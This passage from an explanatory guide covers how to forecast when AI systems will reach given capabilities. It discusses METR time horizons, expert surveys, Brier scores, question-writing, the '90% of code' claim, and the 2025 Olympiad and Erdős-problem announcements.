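# Forecasting when AI will reach a given capability: how to weigh the evidence and the disagreement among experts

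## What a capability forecast is made of

Capability forecasting means estimating when an artificial intelligence (AI) system will be able to do a particular thing, such as prove a famous conjecture, finish a day's programming without help, or predict world events as well as the best human forecasters. A capability here is something that people can show an AI system doing under stated conditions. Governments, investors and AI companies use the estimates to decide how soon to prepare. The field is young, and its leading experts often give dates decades apart for what sounds like the same event.

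### One forecast in four pieces

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This forecast consists of a defined capability, the results so far, a judgment of what those results mean, and a probability for each date.

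The definition rests on the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, times skilled people on most of them, and fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 80% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Small changes in a question's wording produce a different forecast. *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, uses the same eight hours and 80% but counts only a model from the company Anthropic of about the scale of its Claude Opus 4. Another company's model could therefore resolve the survey's question without resolving the one on Metaculus.

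The definition also determines which kind of event is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the first existence of a capability, its wide use, and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

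The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes, about twice the earlier record, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Turning those numbers into a date requires a judgment about future progress. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, a little over 1.2 doublings short of eight hours. METR's 50% horizon (the same measure at a lower success rate) doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR finds the 80% trend very similar. At that pace, reaching eight hours would take about nine more months, but the median expert allowed up to four years. The comparison is rough because the two medians may not come from the same people, but it suggests that many experts expected progress to slow considerably, or doubted that long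 tasks are just bigger versions of short ones.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives some support to the doubt. It reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and so look equal on the chart.

The last part of a forecast is the probability attached to each date. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching the target by 2030, the median practised forecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected between 3 and 4 hours at the end of 2026. They agreed closely about the coming months but differed by up to nine years on the target, so their disagreement comes almost entirely from judgment.

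### A date is a curve

A full capability forecast gives the probability that AI will have reached the capability by each date. A single year, such as 2030, leaves out most of that information. The probability can't fall as the date moves later, so the forecast forms a rising curve. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Period | Chance that it first happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
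|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 13% | 39% |
| 2030 | 11% | 50% |
| 2031 | 8% | 58% |
| 2032 | 6% | 64% |
| 2033–2036 | 16% | 80% |
| 2037–2042 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2042, or never | 10% | – |

A reader can find the date for a given probability by going down the right-hand column to that probability. The 10% date is 2027, the median is 2030 and the 90% date is 2042. The late side of the curve is much longer than the early side, which is common because an event cannot happen before today but delays can last decades.

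A forecaster with this curve would give even odds that the capability will arrive by 2030. Asked which year it will arrive, the same forecaster might naturally say 2028, the most likely single year, despite giving only a 26% chance that it will have arrived by then. Both answers are honest and come from the same beliefs, but a newspaper could report them as a two-year disagreement. Wording also affects what people think they believe. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone, with the definition held fixed, can move estimates of advanced AI by 10 to 15 years.

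Published probability curves are often conditional, and people who quote them often leave out the condition. The same 2026 survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its organisers defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. But these figures are conditional on most of the panel agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% some years after 2050, and the summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that the condition isn't met.

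### Terms and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. METR's suite of software tasks is an example. A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. If five of the last twenty benchmarks of some type reached their ceiling within a year of release, the base rate for the next one is 25%.

Most of the judgments come from domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert works in the field the question is about, such as number theory for a question about prime numbers. A superforecaster has a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, for instance from finishing near the top of a tournament on elections, wars and oil prices, but may know little about any one of them. The practised forecasters in the 2026 survey were superforecasters.

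Forecasters sometimes turn a probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 80% is odds of 4, or four to one, and 10% is odds of one to nine. Odds show differences near 0% and 100% more clearly than percentages do. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds only from 1 to about 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99.

The usual mark for a finished forecast is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

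Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability stated for question *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Squaring the error encourages forecasters to state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Both exaggerating and hedging make the expected score worse. For scale, Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, cites a score of 0.07 for experts who predicted slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead.

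A curve over dates is scored as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the capability has arrived by each date. If the invented capability arrives during 2028, the curve's probabilities for the ends of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 score 0.01, 0.55, 0.37 and 0.25, an average of about 0.29. That is worse than the score for answering 50% on every date, even though the curve had 2028 as the most likely year. Including the four later dates in the table improves the average to 0.19. Because the choice of dates can change a forecaster's score this much, the dates need to be fixed beforehand.

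### Who publishes what

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic see their new models first and can watch their own staff use them at work. Outside evaluators such as METR also test some unreleased models, but they depend on the laboratories for access. The laboratories have products to sell, which may bias them towards optimism, but their internal figures are sometimes less optimistic than outside estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons that analysts infer from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

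Independent evaluators, chiefly METR and the research group Epoch AI, can give rival companies' models the same tests, which lets readers compare them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's daily work and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that lead its combined index of benchmarks. Evaluators have limited staff, so a missing result is weak evidence about a model's ability. In May 2026, for example, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models for which it had no time horizon.

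Expert panels survey the same people repeatedly, which shows how their opinions change. The survey on eight-hour tasks was part of one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Over nine months, LEAP's superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where 10 means an impact comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

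Large surveys of researchers show how opinion varies across a field, including among the many people who never publish a forecast. In the best-known survey, thousands of researchers who had published AI papers gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. That was 13 years earlier than the median in a similar survey the year before.

Anyone can post a probability on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and change it the same day, so the combined estimate can reflect a new model's release long before the next survey.

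Scenario writers put events in order and explain how each leads to the next, so readers can find the step on which a date depends. One group's "Automated Coder" milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, from late 2029 to mid 2028.

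These sources overlap. The AI Futures Project gave new METR measurements as one reason for its revision. LEAP asked about METR's benchmark, and the Metaculus question is also about it. A reader can therefore encounter a single METR result through four sources and mistake it for four separate pieces of evidence.

A March 2025 review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". Company leaders had the best view of coming models but had been too optimistic. Published researchers understood the technology but had been too pessimistic. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

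### Why the date is harder than the direction

Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They trust this shared direction but not the exact dates, which vary widely with the definition of AGI and the forecasting method.

The same thing happens with much shorter forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast made only seven weeks earlier. In mid-January, the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but because recent progress looked faster, Cotra set the median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Then METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Cotra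 had been right to expect faster progress than the long-run trend, but had badly underestimated how much faster. The revised guess was also uncertain, because METR had few tasks that long and its 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a similar exercise a year earlier, Cotra had predicted too much progress on nearly every benchmark.

Better measurement would help, but good measurements of the most capable models are becoming scarcer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful,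 while gains continued on tasks that a computer can check. A forecast based on the trend in checkable tasks may therefore give the wrong date for work that needs judgment.

Slow feedback also makes long-range forecasting hard to learn. A person who forecasts next month's events learns quickly from mistakes, but Sempere points out that ten-year questions offer almost no such practice. Short questions can even teach bad habits. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, a forecaster who always says zero will have a better record than one who says 2% until the catastrophe happens, which will usually take decades.

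Getting from a direction to a date therefore takes several separate tasks. A question such as when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics with a million-dollar prize on each, calls for all of them:

1. Write a question that the facts can settle.
2. Separate results from interpretation and prediction.
3. Judge how far to trust each source.
4. Work out what a benchmark score does and does not show.
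5. Turn measured progress into a range of dates.
6. Find out what the experts disagree about.
7. Check how their earlier forecasts turned out.
8. Combine the forecasts, state a probability and revise it as evidence arrives.

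## Writing a question that can be settled

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether and when a forecast has come true. Without them, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a prediction was right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, that could cause such a disagreement. A team of Claude agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97%.

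The prediction that "AI will soon do research on its own" is too vague to settle. Someone who had made it could claim success, and a critic could reply that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

### Seven choices

The writer of a question first decides which systems count. Anthropic's charts, for instance, show Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once as released. A question that counts internal models can be answered yes sooner, but outsiders then depend on the laboratory to report what those models can do. The writer should also say whether many copies of a model may work together, as they did in the April experiment.

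The question also needs to specify what the task includes. "Research" could mean improving a score on a given problem or running a whole project, including choosing the problem. The question needs a required success rate as well, because a single success doesn't show how often the system would succeed on similar problems. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave its programming tool, Claude Code, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A question that required a 50% success rate would have been settled during those months, but it would still have been open if it had required 80%.

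Rules on human help distinguish an AI that does a task from one that assists with it. Cybench, a benchmark of professional cybersecurity contests, has an "unguided" setting in which the model gets no hints about intermediate steps. A forecasting question about AI doing research might let people state the problem but not suggest methods or correct errors.

Cost matters because an AI can succeed by using more computing power. The April agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. Without a cost limit, a question would also count a success that cost a hundred times as much.

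The question should specify in advance who or what will judge the result. Another Claude model judged whether Anthropic's coding sessions succeeded, for example, and some forecasters will not accept that. The question should also make clear whether the work must be finished, announced or checked by the deadline.

Together, these choices might turn the vague prediction into this question:

> Will an AI system on sale to the public score at least 90% on at least eight of ten open problems in AI safety by 31 December 2027? The system must work without human help once it receives the problems, and use at most $20,000 of computing per problem. A panel named in advance will choose the problems and publish its verdict by 31 March 2028.

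This is much narrower than the original claim. A yes would not show that AI can choose good research problems.

### Four dates

A capability arrives in stages, each with its own date. The first demonstration happens when a system does the task once. Reliable performance begins when a system reaches a stated success rate. Public release happens when outsiders can use such a system, and wide use begins when a stated share of possible users use it.

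The stages do not always come in that order. Coding agents appeared in 2024, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 21 February 2026, between 22% and 29% of those projects showed traces of coding agents, mostly adopted between March and October 2025. Yet Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a research preview in February 2025, had a success rate of only about 26% on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks in late 2025. A forecaster who expected wide use to come only after the tools were reliable on the hardest work would have predicted it too late.

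### The "90% of the code" claim

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said that in programming "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He also expected programmers to keep specifying what software should do and making the main design decisions.

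The window for the 90% prediction ran from 10 June to 10 September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the claim the week he made it as 90% of "all the code produced". In January 2026, Fortune (2026) gave the window as six to nine months. The twelve-month statement is even harder to check, because it was qualified with "may" and no outcome can prove it wrong.

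Of the four dates, the claim is about the date of wide use. Even if models could write 90% of code, programmers might still type most of it themselves. Three versions of the question would cover the main readings of the claim, and each would apply to the 30 days up to 10 September 2025. "Merged" lines are those that a team has accepted into its shared code.

1. **Anthropic:** Did AI write at least 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic?
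2. **Leading laboratories:** Did AI write at least 90% of the lines merged at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google?
3. **All code:** Did AI write at least 90% of the lines that professional developers worldwide produced for work?

The answer for Anthropic was probably no. A little over seven months after the claim, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated from public statements and conversations with employees that AI was writing about 50% of merged lines. The share was probably closer to 90% if it included scripts that people run once and discard. Amodei had by then called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed, he limited this to many of its teams.

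The company's later figures also vary. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, a Fortune article, Nolan (2026) reported that the head of Claude Code put the company-wide share of code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Redwood Research had expected the share to reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the claim, and May 2026 was month 14.

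We can't tell even from the May figure whether Anthropic has reached 90%. The company cannot trace every line that Claude wrote, and its total includes lines that ordinary software generated automatically. If Claude wrote 82% of all merged lines and automatic tools wrote another 10%, Claude's share excluding the automatic lines would be 82/90, or 91%. So the answer can depend on whether automatic code counts, which few question writers would think to specify.

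Google's figures are enough to show that the answer to the question about leading laboratories was no in September 2025. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). In April 2026, Google gave a figure of 75% for code that AI generated and engineers approved, which was still short of 90%.

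For all code, the answer was clearly no. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub. They estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the functions from US contributors and 24.3% of those from Germany. The final version, published in *Science* in 2026, gives a US figure of 29% and uses the word "currently", but the data still describe the end of 2024, according to the Complexity Science Hub, which led the research. Anyone who took 29% as a figure for 2026 would be judging Amodei's forecast by data from before he made it.

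Surveys suggest the share has grown a lot since then. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Sonar in which respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. All of them already used AI at work, which probably raised the figure. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* gives a newer figure of 65%.

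In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 professional developers estimated how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they estimated that agents wrote 47% of it and that they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% alone. These averages add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges. Rescaled to a total of 100%, the first two categories make up about 76%, so AI's share was below 90% in mid-2026 even if all code written with AI help is counted.

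Counting the marks that AI tools leave in public code gives a far lower number. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found that the AI share of changes, excluding routine bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026 in projects with at least one set of changes attributed to AI. Many tools leave no mark, so these figures are lower bounds. In an earlier sample, searching only for Claude Code's own account found 3.3% of the changes identified by a combination of methods. A question about "all code" therefore has to name its measure, because the available measures for the first half of 2026 give figures from 7% to 76%.

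### All tasks and all occupations

Wording can move a forecast by decades even when the definitions are careful. In 2023, AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Sarma and colleagues note that the median for all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 median for all tasks.

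The median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 but, as 80,000 Hours notes, only a 20% chance that they could do every occupation by 2079. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a later date. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully. The survey instructed participants to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage. This counts against the explanations based on deployment and the priesthood, though participants may have missed the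 instructions. The order of the questions may also have mattered. The occupations group first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, which could have made full automation seem harder.

Anyone who quotes either median should also quote its question. An analyst running a new survey could ask the same people both questions, point out any contradiction and let them revise their answers.

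### How questions break

A question can also fail after people have started answering it. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, the median forecast was a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. Epoch AI reports that the organisers had to close the question without an answer after OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. Models could still persuade people, but the question depended on OpenAI continuing to publish a rating. An outside test of persuasion, named in advance as a substitute, could have allowed the organisers to settle it.

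Benchmark results can change as well. The same survey asked for the best score at the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, and the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI's review first gave the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The result that settled the RE-Bench question covered only five of the benchmark's seven machine-learning problems. Several weeks after the survey opened, the organisers also updated the starting scores they showed to participants. Before that, some people forecasting a benchmark of software repairs had started from 55%, when the best score was already about 72%.

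A question can resolve cleanly even though its answer no longer means what people expected. For example, AI can add code that nobody would otherwise have written, so the share of code it writes may overstate how much of programmers' work it has taken over, which is what people took the figure to show. METR (2026) points out that AI may produce wordier code, or greatly speed up the writing of minor code that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as the usual kind. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

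Other work can also limit the benefits of faster coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output. With AI agents, code review became the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, but the company estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These figures measure different things, and a forecaster interested in automated research should ask about the share of research and development that AI leads.

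### Strict and loose criteria

Before a question opens, its writer can check that:

- it states the system, task, success rate, human help, cost, judge and deadline;
- it asks about only one of the four dates;
- every percentage says what counts and what the total includes;
- it fixes the version of any benchmark or framework and names a substitute;
- today's systems clearly do not meet the criteria already;
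- a companion question asks about the thing the measure stands for.

The writer still has to decide how strict the criteria should be. Strict criteria reduce disputes, but the question may not resolve yes until long after the capability starts to matter. For instance, a question that requires a Millennium Prize to be awarded might resolve years after the proof. Looser criteria give earlier warning, but something trivial may meet them, and people may argue about whether it did.

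A question can be too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus's definition of AGI requires general robotic abilities, so the question could stay open after AI can do most remote office jobs. The definition also doesn't require AI to complete long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it without being able to do those jobs.

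Asking about several thresholds makes the choice of any one of them matter less. If forecasters had given dates for AI writing 50%, 80% and 95% of Anthropic's merged code, the company's May 2026 figure would already have settled the first two.

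## Separating results from interpretation and prediction

Much of the evidence for forecasting AI capabilities comes from announcements that mix results, interpretations and predictions. A company might report that its system won a medal (a result), say that this shows a new kind of reasoning (an interpretation), and add that scientific discoveries will follow (a prediction).

An evidence log is a running list of claims, each labeled as a result, an interpretation or a prediction. Each entry contains one claim and also records who made it, the date, the test conditions, and how it was verified. The company's announcement would get three entries, so that a reader who believes the medal result doesn't automatically trust the forecast that came with it.

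### What Directive 203 asks for

US intelligence analysts follow a similar rule. *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all US intelligence agencies in 2015, says that analysts should clearly distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions.

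Analysts should state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information, and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change the judgment. Under the directive, analysts should also describe what affects a source's credibility, such as its access to the facts, its motives, its expertise and the age of its information.

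In an evidence log, results correspond to the directive's "information", and interpretations and predictions are both judgments. Separating the two kinds of judgment is useful because people can test an interpretation against other evidence straight away but must wait to test a prediction. An interpretation has no test conditions, so its log entry can list the main assumption instead. For example, someone who concludes from a competition medal that AI can do research assumes that competition problems resemble research problems.

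### Grades of verification

The log also needs a consistent way to record how well people have checked a result. Five grades cover most cases.

| Grade | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Someone has publicly committed to the claim | Whether it is true |
| Published transcript or paper | Outsiders can check the work | Whether anyone has |
| Grading by outsiders | People who did not build the system have judged its output | How the system produced the output |
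| Machine-checked proof | A program has confirmed every step of the proof | Whether the theorem is the one people care about, and who found the proof |
| Independent repetition | Another team has obtained the result | Whether knowing about the first success helped |

It is worth grading the output and the test conditions separately, because a higher grade is not always better evidence for a forecaster. A machine-checked proof, for which a person or an AI writes the argument as code in a language such as Lean, is the best evidence that a theorem is true. But it doesn't show whether an AI found the proof without help or how much computing it used. Independent repetition is better evidence of the capability.

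### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, Google's systems had solved four problems. AFP's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* notes that they had needed days of computing.

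The two results were equal, but they were not verified to the same standard. OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, after three former IMO medallists had graded each proof independently and agreed on the marks. It also published the proofs. Google DeepMind waited until Monday 21 July to announce its score, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). According to IT-Online, the contest's own coordinators had graded Google's proofs by the criteria they used for students.

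For two days, OpenAI's entry in the log would have relied on published proofs and graders the contest had not appointed. That evidence turned out to be sufficient. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that its author looked at some of the solutions from both companies and found them complete, despite the odd language of OpenAI's.

Outsiders could verify much less about the test conditions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes him as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing was used and whether humans were involved. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google said it gave its model good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

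These details affect what the score means. Scientific American points out that AI models often write several solutions and submit only the best, as if a group of students worked separately and handed in one paper. The mathematician Terence Tao added that a team that fails can withdraw quietly, so the public sees only the successes. The published evidence could not have resolved a forecasting question that set a limit on cost or human help, even though nobody seriously disputed the proofs.

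### Did the medals show a leap in ability?

Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, interpreted the result as a large advance. He wrote that IMO problems demand a new level of sustained creative thinking. He also compared benchmarks by how long their problems take the best humans, and estimated that this time had grown roughly a thousandfold, from 0.1 minutes for school arithmetic to 100 minutes for the IMO.

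Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives the opposing argument, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50. Google's specialised system AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved one rated 30 in a US contest. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new systems had passed 30 or 40.

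Epoch AI also read the proofs and found that the five solved problems mostly took obvious approaches, while the sixth needed creativity and abstraction. It did see progress in reliability, because each system produced five proofs without a logical gap despite having only one submission.

The argument assumes that problems which are hard for people are also hard for AI, and Problem 1 is a counterexample. Chen rated it 5, the easiest of the six, yet none of the public models in one independent test solved it. A person can solve it by noticing a simple fact about the sides of a triangle. The experimental systems lacked that spatial intuition and needed paragraphs of algebra. So they solved at least one problem that the tested public models had not, although Epoch AI guesses that the only difference was more time to think.

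Before the contest, Epoch AI published what it would conclude from various outcomes, which is good practice because it makes it harder to fit the interpretation to the result. It wrote that a language model solving Problem 3 or Problem 6, usually the hardest, would at minimum be a leap in writing proofs. Both systems solved Problem 3, but Epoch did not call it a leap because that year's Problem 3 was unusually easy. The change was reasonable, but the advance statement would have worked better with a difficulty rating instead of a problem number.

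Later evidence mostly supports Epoch's view of the five problems. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang prompted models to check and refine their own proofs. This method reached gold-medal level on the same problems with each of three publicly available models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the contest, so much of the ability already existed and could be used with the right method.

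But the medals came during a period of very fast progress. In September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini solved a problem that no student team had solved at the world finals of a university programming contest (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). Eight months later, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture. Neither success shows what the July systems could do, since both came from later work, but they do show that it is risky to read "we didn't learn much" as "not much has changed". Epoch argued only that the contest was a weak test, which is no reason to expect slow progress.

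OpenAI's Noam Brown also made a prediction in July, that AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. He gave no deadline and no measure. The log for the Olympiad, with later evidence added, looks like this:

| Claim | Who and when (2025) | Kind | Conditions or main assumption | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model solved five of six problems | OpenAI, 19 July | Result | Contest time limits, no tools or internet; computing not disclosed | Published proofs, graded by three former medallists |
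| A model solved five of six problems | Google DeepMind, 21 July | Result | Contest time limits; past solutions and general hints supplied; computing not disclosed | Published proofs, graded by IMO coordinators |
| The model showed a new level of creative thinking | Alexander Wei, 19 July | Interpretation | The five solved problems needed creativity | Weak: the proofs mostly took obvious routes |
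| The models became more reliable but showed no new ability | Epoch AI, 7 August | Interpretation | Human difficulty ratings also fit AI | Fairly good: public models later matched the score, but Problem 1 counts against it |
| AI is close to contributing substantially to science | Noam Brown, July | Prediction | No deadline or measure | Came true for mathematics by May 2026, on a reasonable reading |

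### Two claims about Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists about 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős, another mathematician. OpenAI staff falsely announced in October 2025 that AI had solved problems from this list, but a similar announcement in May 2026 was true.

The October claim became stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to a post saying that GPT-5 had "solved" one problem by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Finally, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

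Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post. The real result was that GPT-5 was very good at searching the literature, which Bloom described as useful and impressive.

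Some critics then went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". But a misleading post about ten problems was evidence about how carefully OpenAI checked its announcements, and a poor guide to what its models would be able to do seven months later.

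On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The model found arrangements, for arbitrarily large *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, and the model replaced that system with a sequence of increasingly complex ones.

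Three entries in the log would have told the announcements apart on the first day:

- **The verification.** The October claim was a social media post, with no new proof to check. In May, OpenAI released the proof and a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, who had checked the argument and written a simpler version. One of them was the Thomas Bloom who had exposed the October claim.
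- **The exact claim.** To "find" a solution can mean to work it out or to look it up. The May announcement stated a theorem, so readers knew exactly what the model was supposed to have proved.
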